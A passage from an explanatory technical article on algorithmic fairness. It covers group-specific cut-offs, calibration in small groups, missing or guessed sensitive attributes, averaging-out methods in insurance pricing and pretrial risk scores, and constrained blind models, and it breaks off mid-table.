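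Developers can use existing software to set a separate cut-off for each group. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on methods for reducing bias, describes a tool in the Fairlearn toolkit that searches for the best combination of cut-offs. It warns that meeting a fairness criterion exactly often makes the decisions significantly less accurate. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a narrower method, which changes decisions only for people whose scores fall in a band around the cut-off.

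With separate cut-offs, two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. Plecko and Bareinboim proved that separate cut-offs change only the direct effect of the attribute. In the hiring test, they would leave the effect of 0.6 through the degree in place and offset it with a direct preference of 0.588 for women. The total gap would match the gap in the labels, but the decisions would still fail weak business necessity.

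Direct preferences of this kind may also be illegal. For that reason, *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) keeps a single cut-off for all groups and sets it by weighing missed high-risk cases, the number of interventions and the differences between groups. As the music test shows, moving a common cut-off can greatly widen a gap or reverse it.

### Whether a decision is equally reliable for both groups

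An optimal aware model's scores are calibrated within groups, but applying a cut-off can remove this property too. At a cut-off of 0.5 on the music course, 13.6% of rejected women would have passed the final test, compared with 5.0% of rejected men, so a rejection predicts failure less reliably for women than for men.

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, show how to restore sufficiency, so that the success rate among accepted people is the same in both groups, as is the rate among rejected people. Their method finds the pairs of success rates each group can achieve, then picks the best pair that both can achieve. This may require group-specific rules that are partly random.

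On the music course, the best such rule accepts 47.5% of each sex, which closes the gap. It leaves decisions about women unchanged and deliberately makes decisions about men less accurate by rejecting some men who passed the initial test and accepting a few who failed. This raises men's error rate from 7.25% to 11.75%, the same as women's. In the hiring test, a single cut-off already satisfies sufficiency, so the method would not reduce the gap of 0.6.

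## Small groups, limited data and missing attributes

An optimal aware model gets each group's average score right, but no developer has one. A real model is trained on a limited number of past cases, its formula may be too simple to use the attribute well, and the records may not show which group each person belongs to. Each of these problems can bring back the disparity that including the attribute should remove.

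### Learning from a sample

Suppose the music school trains its models on the records of 100 women and 100 men, then applies them to all its students. The blind model estimates only two pass rates, one for each result on the initial test, and its gap is close to 0.04 in almost every sample. The aware model estimates four, each from about 50 students. Its gap averages zero over many samples, but with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so in roughly a third of samples it introduces a larger disparity than the blind model. With 1,000 students of each sex, the standard deviation falls to 0.013 and the aware model almost always introduces less disparity.

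Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved a general limit on such errors. It depends on the excess risk, which is the model's expected loss minus that of the optimal aware model. For squared error,

calibration error in group a ≤ 2 × √(excess risk / P(A = a))

The calibration error is the average distance between a person's score and the outcome rate among group members with that score. The difference between a group's average score and its overall outcome rate cannot be larger than this error.

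A model can be nearly optimal overall and still be badly wrong about a small group. The blind music model has an excess risk of about 0.0009. Since half the students are women, the formula allows a calibration error of up to 0.09 for them, and the model's average prediction for them is off by 0.02. If women were 1% of the students, the same excess risk would allow an error of up to 0.61.

Liu and colleagues tested ordinary training on census incomes and on records of Florida defendants. The scores were fairly close to calibrated for many different groups, even when the model did not receive the group as an input, so adding the attribute would correct little in data like these.

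### Models too simple to use the attribute

A linear regression with a term for sex shifts every woman's prediction by the same amount, so it can't account for a feature whose relationship to the outcome differs between groups. On the music course, passing the initial test raises a man's chance of passing the final one by 0.86 and a woman's by 0.77. A model with a single weight for the initial result uses 0.81 for both sexes.

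| Students | Actual pass rate | Blind model | Aware model, shift only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who failed the initial test | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.114 |
| Women who passed it | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.926 |
| Men who failed it | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.074 |
| Men who passed it | 0.907 | 0.905 | 0.886 |

The shift-only model's predictions average 0.5 for both sexes, so it introduces no disparity. Its squared error is lower than the blind model's for both sexes, but its predictions for students who passed the initial test are worse than the blind model's. The school could fix this by adding an interaction term (the product of sex and initial result) or by training a separate model for each sex.

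Simple models can also fail people who belong to two groups at once. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) construct a dataset in which the correct answer is yes for all 25 young men and all 25 older women, and no for all 24 young women and all 27 older men. A blind model with no other features predicts no for everyone and makes 50 errors. The best linear classifier with one indicator for sex and one for age makes 24 errors, all on the young women, whom the blind model classified correctly. A linear regression on the same two indicators would match the averages for women, men, the young and the old, yet predict about 0.5 for young women, whose true average is zero.

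### The fair-use conditions

People who disclose a personal trait usually expect a more accurate prediction in return. Suriyakumar and colleagues express this expectation as two conditions, which every group should meet:

- Rationality: the group's error is no higher under the aware model than under the blind model.
- Envy-freeness: the group's error is no higher with its own attribute value than it would be with any other group's value.

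An optimal aware model meets both conditions if we measure error with the training loss. Its prediction, E(Y | X, A), has the lowest expected loss for people with those inputs, so neither the blind prediction nor another group's prediction can do better on average. A violation means that the trained model is not optimal or that the auditor uses a different measure of error. The conditions do not guarantee correct group averages, since a model can have lower error than the blind model and still be wrong.

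Checking them requires only one extra model:

1. Train a blind model on the same data.
2. On data held back from training, compare each group's error under the two models.
3. Rescore each group as if its members belonged to every other group in turn.
4. Test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

Six groups require 6 comparisons for rationality and 30 for envy-freeness. The paper's hypotheses for the rationality test are reversed, so rejecting the null hypothesis as written would show a gain instead of a harm.

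Suriyakumar and colleagues ran the check on six clinical datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. They encoded the attributes in three ways: an indicator for each attribute, an indicator for each combined group (such as women over 60), and a separate model for each combined group. The table gives the gain in test accuracy over the blind model for logistic regression, in percentage points. A negative number means the group did worse. Five of the tasks grouped patients by age and sex, and the last by age and HIV status.

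| Task | Patients | Groups | Overall, combined indicators | Worst group, combined indicators | Overall, separate models | Worst group, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | 6 | −0.7 | −7.8 | +7.0 | −7.8 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock, eICU data | 1,341 | 4 | −0.4 | −3.1 | −0.9 | −8.6 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock, MIMIC data | 5,289 | 4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
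| Heart disease | 181 | 4 | −1.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 | −8.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 25,366 | 6 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +3.2 | −0.6 |
| Death in intensive care, SAPS data | 7,797 | 4 | 0.0 | −12.2 | +0.4 | −23.3 |

Separate models raised overall accuracy in five of the six tasks, but at least one group did worse in five of the six. With the most common set-up, logistic regression with an indicator for each attribute, the paper reports a statistically significant violation for at least one group in four of the six tasks for error rates, five for ranking accuracy and five for calibration. These frequencies are rough, because the tests used a 10% significance level and the detailed counts are inconsistent. For sleep apnea, the paper lists six groups with gains and four with violations, although there are only six groups.

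Small samples explain only some of the harm. In the sleep apnea data, adding indicators for age and sex lowered the overall training error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Overfitting cannot explain these increases because they occurred on the data used to fit the model. More likely causes are that the model adds up separate effects of age and sex, and that logistic regression minimises cross-entropy instead of the error rate.

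The paper's longest case concerns 2,066 critically ill patients with kidney failure who needed continuous dialysis. A logistic regression predicted which patients would die. According to the paper's table, adding indicators for sex and race reduced the error rate by 8.1 points for white men but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men of other races. (The text gives a different range of gains.) Men in the last group would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race.

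Suriyakumar and colleagues propose giving each group whichever model performs best for it: the blind model, the aware model or one trained only on that group. For Black women, a separate model reduced the error rate by at least 33 percentage points from the aware model's 55.5%. Choosing each group's best model on the test data tends to exaggerate such improvements, especially in small groups.

Choosing between models by overall accuracy can also create violations. In another constructed example, an aware model can use only one of two diagnostic tests. The first cuts errors in the larger group from 20 to 5 and leaves the smaller group with 20. The second cuts errors in the smaller group from 20 to 10 and leaves the larger group with 20. The first test gives higher overall accuracy, so a developer using that criterion would choose it even though it helps only the larger group.

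### How many groups a dataset can test

An aware model's advantage over a blind model in the training data may be due to chance. In one of the paper's examples, a group has 60 positive and 65 negative cases in the training data, so the aware model predicts negative for all its members. It makes five fewer errors on the group than a blind model that predicts positive for everyone. In the population, the group has 130 positive and 120 negative cases, and the aware model makes ten more errors than the blind one.

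Suriyakumar and colleagues derived a group size large enough to ensure that a gain carries over to new cases. For a linear classifier with 26 features, a five-point gain and 95% confidence, their formula requires more than 400,000 people in the group. This is a worst-case guarantee, and an ordinary power calculation gives a far smaller number.

Suppose the aware and blind models disagree about 10% of a group's members, and the aware model's error rate is two points lower. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 1,540 members of the group. Two yes-or-no attributes create four groups, and a test set of 10,000 people is large enough if the groups are equal in size. Three attributes create eight groups, for which 10,000 people are too few. Even with 1,540 people in each of four groups, the chance of detecting the gain in all four is only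 0.8⁴, or 41%.

In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) studied this problem formally by looking at the gain of the group that benefits least, which is positive only if every group gains. They derived a lower bound on the probability that a test of this gain gives the wrong answer, given the group sizes, the number of attributes and the gain that the developer hopes to show. Earlier theory by Monteiro Paes and colleagues had covered only yes-or-no measures such as the error rate, and assumed groups of equal size. Some of the real datasets that Cornelis and colleagues examined could not support a reliable test, so even if an attribute helped every group, nobody could have proved it from those data.

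The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. A dataset of 10,000 people would have fewer than four people per group on average. If a group has only one person, a model's accuracy for that group can only be 0 or 1.

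Some auditing methods respond by relaxing the standard for small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this can leave a small group with no protection. If an auditor multiplies each group's shortfall in accuracy by its share of the population and accepts any result up to 0.01, the model will always pass for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, however inaccurate it is for that group.

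They suggest setting a minimum accuracy and stating who bears the burden of proof. An "optimist" accepts the model unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum, while a "pessimist" rejects it unless the data show that every group exceeds the minimum. If a model is correct for 70% of a group of 50 people, the optimist would accept any minimum up to about 81% and the pessimist only up to 59%. With 1,000 people, these limits become 72% and 68%. If a developer adds a sensitive attribute and finds "no significant harm" in a small group, the model has passed only the optimist's test.

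### Penalties and training time

Developers often penalise large coefficients to stop a model from fitting noise in a small sample. Ridge regression does this by adding λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the mean squared error. Penalising coefficients can also weaken the correction that makes an aware model fair.

In the linear version of the music course, where the initial score is 2M − A, the aware model exactly recovers aptitude when there is no penalty. A penalty shrinks both of its weights, and the weight on sex shrinks faster.

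| λ | Weight on initial score | Weight on sex | Women's average prediction minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.43 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 | −0.36 |

Here the developer can remove the gap by exempting the weight on sex from the penalty. That weight then always equals the weight on the initial score, and the gap is zero for every λ.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analysed ridge regression with two groups, but they use "amplification" in a different sense. They mean that the difference in test error between the groups is larger with one pooled model that does not receive the attribute than with a separate model for each group. Their theory and simulations show that this can occur even when the groups are equal in size and no feature is spuriously correlated with the label.

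With a strong penalty, the two arrangements have about the same difference in error. As the penalty weakens, pooling generally increases the difference in models with more parameters than training cases and reduces it in smaller models. Subramonian and colleagues treat training for a time t as roughly equivalent to a penalty of 1/t, so stopping early acts like a strong penalty. That avoids amplification by their measure, but in the music example it would leave part of the test's bias uncorrected. Before tuning the penalty, a developer therefore has to decide whether to equalise errors or averages.

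Training one model on pooled data from all groups sometimes works better than training a separate model for each. Subramonian and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Separate neural networks had very different error rates for the two colours, because the network for green digits was trained on so many wrong labels. A pooled network did about equally well on both, since what it learned from the red digits also applied to the green. Fully separate models use the attribute as much as possible, but they give up this shared information. They make most sense when the features relate to the outcome differently in each group and each group has plenty of data.

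Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that most reduces the average loss. A small group contributes little to that average. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues proved in *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) that when the majority greatly outnumbers the minority, the parameters that fit only the majority lie very close to those that fit everybody. Training can look finished when it reaches the majority's solution but still need many more steps to learn the minority's patterns.

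They measured the delay with a neural network trained on census incomes. High-income women made up 3% of the training data, and the network needed 416% more training to reach 90% accuracy for them than to reach 90% overall. In an image-recognition task where one class had 1% of its usual number of pictures, the extra training ranged from 145% for the largest network to 450% for the smallest. Most of these figures describe accuracy on the training data, so they show how slowly a network fits a minority, not how well it would predict new cases.

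A network that overlooks high-income women will tend to underestimate women's average chance of a high income, which would widen the gap between the sexes. Bachoc and colleagues did not test whether adding an attribute helps, but it would not remove the delay by itself, because gradient descent also learns a small group's correction slowly. Suppose a model trained with squared error has one adjustable constant for each group and a step size of 0.1. The error in the constant halves about every 3 steps for a group that makes up 97% of the data, and about every 115 steps for a group that makes up 3%. A developer who adds the attribute should therefore watch each group's loss, not just the average, to decide when to stop training.

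### Withheld, wrong and coarse attributes

The sensitive attribute is often missing from the records because privacy and lending rules limit what organisations may ask, and because people decline to answer. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for incomplete data, cites a finding that only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta. *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes* (Shah, Shen and colleagues, 2023) adds that survey respondents who fear discrimination may answer unreliably, and that some organisations deliberately add noise to protect privacy.

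The music course shows how much of the blind model's disparity returns when the school trains an otherwise optimal model on imperfect records of sex.

| Record of sex | Introduced disparity |
|---|---|
| Correct for everyone | 0 |
| Missing for a random 30% of students | 0.012 |
| Wrong for a random 10% | 0.015 |
| Wrong for a random 20% | 0.026 |
| Missing for everyone | 0.040 |

Students with no recorded sex receive the blind model's predictions, so the disparity is proportional to their number. Wrong records cause more disparity than missing ones. If a share r of the records is wrong, about 4r(1 − r) of the blind model's disparity returns, or 36% when one record in ten is wrong.

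Errors in reported attributes are often not random. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that people will report an attribute truthfully only if the model meets the fair-use conditions, but this assumes that they want an accurate prediction, and a music student may prefer a high one. Under the aware model, students who passed the initial test get a slightly higher score if they are listed as men, and students who failed get a higher score if they are listed as women. If everyone reported whichever sex gave the better score, the gap would be 0.039, almost as large as under a model that doesn't use sex as an input.

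Coarse categories cause a similar problem. The US census tables that researchers commonly use to guess race combine Asians and Pacific Islanders, and put everyone of mixed race in one category. An aware model can match the average outcome for such a category, but it has no input identifying the groups within the category, so it can widen or narrow the gaps between them just as a blind model can.

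### Guessing race from a name and address

When race is missing, US analysts commonly estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines two census figures:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | area)

Suppose 80% of a neighbourhood's residents belong to group 1, but a certain surname is four times as common in group 0. The two pieces of evidence cancel, so a resident with that surname is equally likely to belong to either group. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) describes the method's weaknesses. It assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within a racial group, although people tend to live near others like themselves. The census also undercounts minorities, and its surname list omits names with fewer than 100 bearers.

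A US regulator used such guesses, made with BISG, to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and critics objected that the method exaggerated racial gaps. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explained how this can happen. In its example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one of the same size. Group a makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and everyone else belongs to group b. The true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assigns every resident to their neighbourhood's larger group would find a gap of 100 points.

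In a second example, the lender approves members of group b more often than their neighbours in group a, but still favours the rich neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but the same analyst would find 46.

Chen and colleagues recommend counting each person partly in both groups, in proportion to the probability of belonging to each. This gives the correct 40 points in the first example but an incorrect 18 in the second. The weighted estimate equals the gap that an optimal blind model would show if its only inputs were the variables used to guess race, so it differs from the true gap by the same blending term. It is correct if race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same name and address. If a lender discriminates directly, treating black applicants worse than white applicants with the same name and address, the estimate is too small.

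Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues improve guesses of a person's race by adding context, such as whether the person received a loan or which party they belong to. Their method starts from the census figures for an area and updates them with local records in which race is known. It produced more accurate estimates of disparity in data on home loans and voters. It suits audits better than predictions, because a lender cannot use the outcome of a loan application to guess the applicant's race before deciding that outcome.

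### Training a model on the guess

When the sensitive attribute is missing, developers can guess it from a person's surname and address. If the model already receives those inputs, the guess adds no information, so an optimal model gains nothing from it. If the model lacks them, the guess is another proxy that may improve the predictions, but the model still doesn't have the true attribute.

The proof that an aware model introduces no disparity still applies, but only to the guessed groups. Between the real groups, the gap can be wider or narrower than in the labels. An auditor who relies on the same guess would miss the problem. When the music school's records of sex are wrong for a random 10% of students, the model's average output is exactly 0.5 for both recorded women and recorded men, but the disparity between actual women and men is 0.015.

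Methods that enforce a fairness target have the same difficulty. Shah and colleagues trained models on census income data to make predictions independent of the sensitive attribute, but supplied the attribute for less than 1% of people. Models trained as if this small sample were exact could not get below a certain level of unfairness, however strict the target. The researchers then drew many random subsamples from the known attributes and required the model to meet the target in all of them. On several datasets, the resulting models were nearly as fair as models trained with everyone's attribute known.

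Other methods do without the attribute. Wang and colleagues review some that look for the people whom the model serves worst and try to improve their results. They warn that these people may simply be hard-to-predict cases, including outliers, rather than members of a disadvantaged group. They also caution that a weak proxy for the attribute can make a model's bias look larger or smaller than it is.

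A modest sample with reliable attributes is often more useful than guessed attributes for everyone. On the music course, verified records for about 430 women and 430 men would be enough to estimate the blind model's introduced disparity of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.02. Halving that error would take four times as many records.

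## Using the attribute in training but not in the individual prediction

A developer with a reliable sample can train an aware model on it, even if the model is not allowed to use the attribute of each new person it scores. Several methods learn from records that include the sensitive attribute, then give any two people with the same features the same score. This can stop a feature from acting as a stand-in for the attribute, but it also loses the correction that removed the gap on the music course.

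### Averaging out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed such a method for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for something. They tried it on data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, a US system for unemployed workers. For a linear model, it has two steps:

1. Fit Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂A to past cases, with the attribute included.
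2. Score each new person with β₀ + β₁X + β₂Ā, where Ā is the attribute's average over the whole population.

Including A in the regression means that β₁ measures how the feature relates to the label among people of the same group. Otherwise, β₁ would include part of the attribute's effect. The second step adds the same constant to everyone's score, so a person's attribute does not directly affect their prediction.

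The same idea works for any aware model. If group 1 makes up a share p of the population, the averaged-out score is

h(X) = p × E(Y | X, A = 1) + (1 − p) × E(Y | X, A = 0)

In the degrees example, the aware model reproduces the prejudiced reviewers' scores of 6 for every man and 4 for every woman. Averaging its predictions over gender gives everyone a 5, which removes both the gap between men and women and the blind model's penalty for statistics degrees.

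On the music course, averaging out gender gives students who failed the initial test a prediction of (0.136 + 0.050) / 2 = 0.093, and students who passed it 0.905. The average prediction is then 0.479 for women and 0.519 for men. The gap is 0.041, about the same as the blind model's 0.040, although the labels have no gap between women and men.

The results differ because sex plays a different part in each aware model. With the reviewers, the effect of sex is the prejudice itself, so discarding it is an improvement. With the music students, that effect corrects for a biased test, so discarding it leaves the test's bias in the scores.

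### Why the weights matter

A blind model also averages over the two groups, but it weights group 1 by e(X), the share of people with features X who belong to it, and the other group by 1 − e(X). It therefore gives more weight to group 1's average when a person's features suggest that they belong to group 1. Averaging out uses the same weight p for everyone, whatever their features. If a developer replaced p with e(X), averaging out would reproduce the blind model.

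With d(X) again as the difference between the groups' average labels among people with features X, the change of weights alters the gap as follows:

gap(averaged out) = gap(blind) − E[(e(X) − p)² d(X)] / (p(1 − p))

The last term is the part of the blind model's gap that comes from using features as stand-ins for the attribute. For the degrees it is 0.09 × (−2) / 0.25 = −0.72, which is the blind model's whole gap. For the music students it is only about 0.0001, because the initial test is such a weak predictor of a student's sex.

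Averaging out therefore protects against one kind of label bias better than a blind model does. If prejudice adds a fixed amount to the labels of everyone in a group, the blind model passes on part of it (36% in the degrees example), while averaging out passes on none because the prejudice changes every score by the same constant.

### Insurance prices

Actuaries use the same formula. Lindholm and colleagues defined three prices, which *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) restates. The best-estimate price is an aware model's prediction of a customer's claims, the unawareness price is a blind model's prediction, and the discrimination-free price is the aware model's prediction averaged over the values of the protected trait. The paper objects to the unawareness price because the blind model implicitly infers the protected trait from the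 other features.

Suppose half of an insurer's drivers are men and half of all drivers live in the city. Men make up 80% of city drivers and 20% of country drivers. The expected claims and the resulting prices are:

| Area | Claims, men | Claims, women | Blind price | Averaged-out price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 500 | 300 | 460 | 400 |
| Country | 300 | 200 | 220 | 250 |

Under the blind price, city drivers pay 240 more than country drivers, partly because most city drivers are men. Averaging out sex reduces the difference to 150, which is the average effect of living in the city for a driver of a given sex.

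But the averaged prices bring in 325 per driver, while claims average 340. The extra cost of insuring men is highest in the city, where most of them live, and the equal weights ignore this pattern. The insurer could close the gap by raising every price by 4.6% or by changing the weights. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) allows the weights to follow either the population shares or "another socially justified" distribution. With a weight of 60% on the men's figures, the prices become 420 and 260, which cover the claims exactly.

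If the protected trait doesn't help predict claims once the insurer knows the other features, all three prices are equal. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an example in which the best-estimate and unawareness prices agree even though both permitted features depend on the protected trait. Similarly, pass rates in the hiring test depend only on the degree, so averaging out sex leaves the gap of 0.012 between men and women unchanged.

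*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), a newer alternative, changes the probabilities used to calculate the price so that the price becomes insensitive to the protected trait. This can produce very different prices from averaging. In the paper's numerical example, the price for the riskiest customers rose above even the best estimate for men, the costlier group, whereas an averaged-out price always lies between the two groups' best estimates.

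### Pretrial risk scores

Courts use risk scores to help decide which defendants to release before trial. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) adapted Pope and Sydnor's method to such scores and added a second procedure. They call the adapted method the "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm, and its linear form is averaging out. The second procedure, "minorities-as-whites", fits a model to white defendants only and applies it to everyone.

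They illustrate both with 50 Black and 50 white defendants, where the label is whether a defendant misses a court date. Eight in ten of the Black defendants and three in ten of the white defendants have a criminal record. In a regression that includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33.0. Without race, a record adds 70.7 points, because it now also stands in for race. The average predictions are:

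| Model | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Blind | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Averaging out | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Fitted to white defendants | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The second procedure lowers the risk scores of both groups but hardly narrows the gap between them, because a record is an especially strong sign of risk among the white defendants in this example.

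Yang and Dobbie suggest fitting the model to white defendants because biased policing may distort their records less. The procedure could then learn a more accurate relationship between past and future behaviour, but it would still apply that relationship to Black defendants' distorted records. On the music course, a model fitted only to men would give women an average of 0.457 and men 0.500, a slightly wider gap than the blind model's. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that they know of no systematic remedy for mismeasured inputs. They define any gap that remains after their procedures as not "unwarranted", so the gap on the music course would not count as unwarranted either.

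They tested the procedures on 264,379 New York City arraignments from November 2008 to November 2013, all involving Black or white men whom judges had released before trial. Black defendants made up 76% of the cases. About 16% of the Black defendants and 10% of the white defendants missed a court date. The inputs included age, current charges, past convictions, earlier missed court dates and the average income of the county of arrest. Every input was correlated with race, so excluding all correlated inputs would have left nothing to predict with.

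Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same inputs. Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

| Model | Black share of those released, 50% release rate | Black share, 70% rate | Black share, 90% rate | Missed court, 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 63.6% | 69.0% | 73.8% | 8.35% |
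| Blind | 69.5% | 71.8% | 74.3% | 8.38% |
| Averaging out | 70.4% | 72.2% | 74.3% | 8.40% |
| Fitted to white defendants | 70.3% | 71.8% | 74.5% | 8.42% |

Most of the change comes from keeping race out of the score, which raises the Black share by 5.9 points at a 50% release rate. Also removing the proxy effects adds only 0.9 points. The paper's coefficients imply a similar pattern in the gap between the groups' average predicted risk, which is about 5.6 points for the aware model, 2.4 for the blind one and 2.1 after averaging out race.

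Yang and Dobbie estimate that, at a 50% release rate, averaging out would have freed 3,500 more Black defendants than the blind model over the five years, with 76 more missed court dates. Both figures appear to be twice as large as they should be, because they match the differences in the table multiplied by all 379,048 cases that had a bail hearing, and only half of those defendants would have been released. The corrected figures are about 1,740 and 38. The simulation also relies on defendants whom judges released, and those they detained might have behaved differently.

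Both procedures use race to build the model but not to score an individual defendant. Yang and Dobbie argue that this makes them constitutional, though a court might disagree.

### Models that are not linear

Averaging over the attribute works only if training assigns the attribute's effect to the attribute and not to its proxies. Yang and Dobbie discuss an objection by the legal scholar Talia Gillis. Gillis tested the method with lasso regression, which drops inputs that add little to the predictions. The lasso kept race in some random training samples and dropped it in others. When it drops race, averaging over race changes nothing, and the proxies keep their inflated weights.

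Yang and Dobbie reply that developers can first remove from each input the part that race predicts, then train any model on what remains. But this is a different method with different results. In their example with 100 defendants, it would replace a criminal record with the difference between the person's record and the group's average. A record would count as 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for a Black defendant and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for a white one. With the regression's weight of 54.1 points, a Black defendant with a record would score 27 points lower than a white defendant with the same record. The court would need to know each defendant's race, and the method would no longer treat otherwise identical people alike. But it would remove the gap on the music course, because it allows for the lower pass rate among women.

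Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, apply averaging to finished models of any kind. Their method runs the model twice for each person, once with each value of the attribute, and takes the simple average:

h(X) = ½ × (f(X, 0) + f(X, 1))

The developer does not need to retrain the model or know the person's group. Equal weights match population shares only when the groups are the same size. In the New York data, where 76% of defendants were Black, equal weights would lower every score from the linear model by about 0.9 percentage points. The ranking would stay the same, but more people would score below a fixed cut-off and be released.

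Arévalo and Oliva tested the method on three common datasets. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the groups' rates of positive predictions, both before and after averaging.

| Dataset and attribute | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | 18.7 → 11.6 | 19.3 → 18.4 | 18.5 → 16.5 |
| COMPAS reoffending, race | 23.6 → 16.3 | 18.3 → 13.4 | 18.2 → 14.1 |
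| German credit, age | 10.7 → 5.1 | 6.0 → 4.3 | 7.0 → 4.1 |

Accuracy never fell by more than 0.63 points. Averaging hardly changed the random forest's gap for census income, probably because the forest relied on proxies for sex such as marital status, which stay the same when the method switches the recorded sex. The experiments did not compare averaging with a blind model, so they don't show that it works better than leaving the attribute out.

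The paper's theoretical guarantees are weaker than they look. It proves that the averaged scores are independent of the attribute if the features are, but any blind model's scores would then be independent of it too. It also claims that the remaining difference in error rates cannot exceed half of the average change in the prediction when the attribute is switched. The hiring test is a counterexample. Switching an applicant's sex doesn't change the prediction, so the claimed limit is zero, yet the average score is 0.506 for men who pass and 0.494 for women who pass. The paper concludes that averaging cannot introduce new unfairness, but on the music course it raises the gap from zero to 0.041.

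### Forcing equal outcomes from a blind model

Other methods use the attribute in training to make a blind model give both groups similar results. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) call these methods disparate learning processes. For example, such a method may search for the most accurate blind model whose acceptance rates for men and women are nearly equal.

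In the music course, a blind model can close the gap between women's and men's average scores only by giving everyone the same score. Its only feature is the initial test, which 47.5% of women and 52.5% of men pass, so the gap is 5% of the difference between the score for a pass and the score for a fail. Giving everyone the same score would raise the model's mean squared error from 0.086 to 0.25, whereas the aware model closes the gap with an error of 0.085.

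If the model has other features that are related to sex, it can use those instead. Lipton and colleagues proved that this is never more accurate than setting a separate cut-off for each group, and is less accurate unless the two rules make the same decisions. The argument runs as follows:

1. Fix the share of each group that the decision-maker will accept.
2. The most accurate rule accepts the members of each group with the highest probability of success, given their features and their group. This amounts to one cut-off per group.
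3. Any other rule with the same shares must reject somebody with a higher probability and accept a member of the same group with a lower one.

Each such swap reduces accuracy. If a rule accepts a woman with a 40% chance of success and rejects a woman with a 90% chance, an average of 0.5 of the two decisions will be correct. Accepting the second woman and rejecting the first would raise that average to 1.5. The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows these probabilities exactly, which is unrealistic for small groups.

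A flexible enough blind model can reproduce the separate cut-offs if the features reveal the attribute completely. If they reveal it only partly, the model favours people who resemble members of the disadvantaged group.

Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past hiring had depended only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The researchers then trained a model that did not take gender as an input, using a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits the difference in hiring rates between men and women. The model hired women at 105% of the men's rate, but it did so by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, who would have had about a 99% chance of being hired under the old practice. It also accepted long-haired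 men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale with real data on about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The features predicted gender only weakly. A model trained to guess it ranked a random woman and a random man in the correct order 59% of the time.

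Without any constraint, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. Zafar's method raised this to 77.6%, the highest it could reach. Of the 43 applicants who lost their place as a result, five were women whose other features looked typical of men. Using separate cut-offs for men and women raised the figure to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to almost 100% with a further drop in accuracy of less than one percentage point.

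Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, explain that such a model favours applicants in subfields that already attract more women, such as human–computer interaction, and lowers the scores of those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. Women in the most male-dominated subfields are therefore worse off, and future applicants have a reason to avoid those subfields.

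Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets, setting the separate cut-offs to match the accuracy of Zafar's method. The table gives the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's.

| Dataset and attribute | No constraint | Zafar's method | Separate cut-offs |
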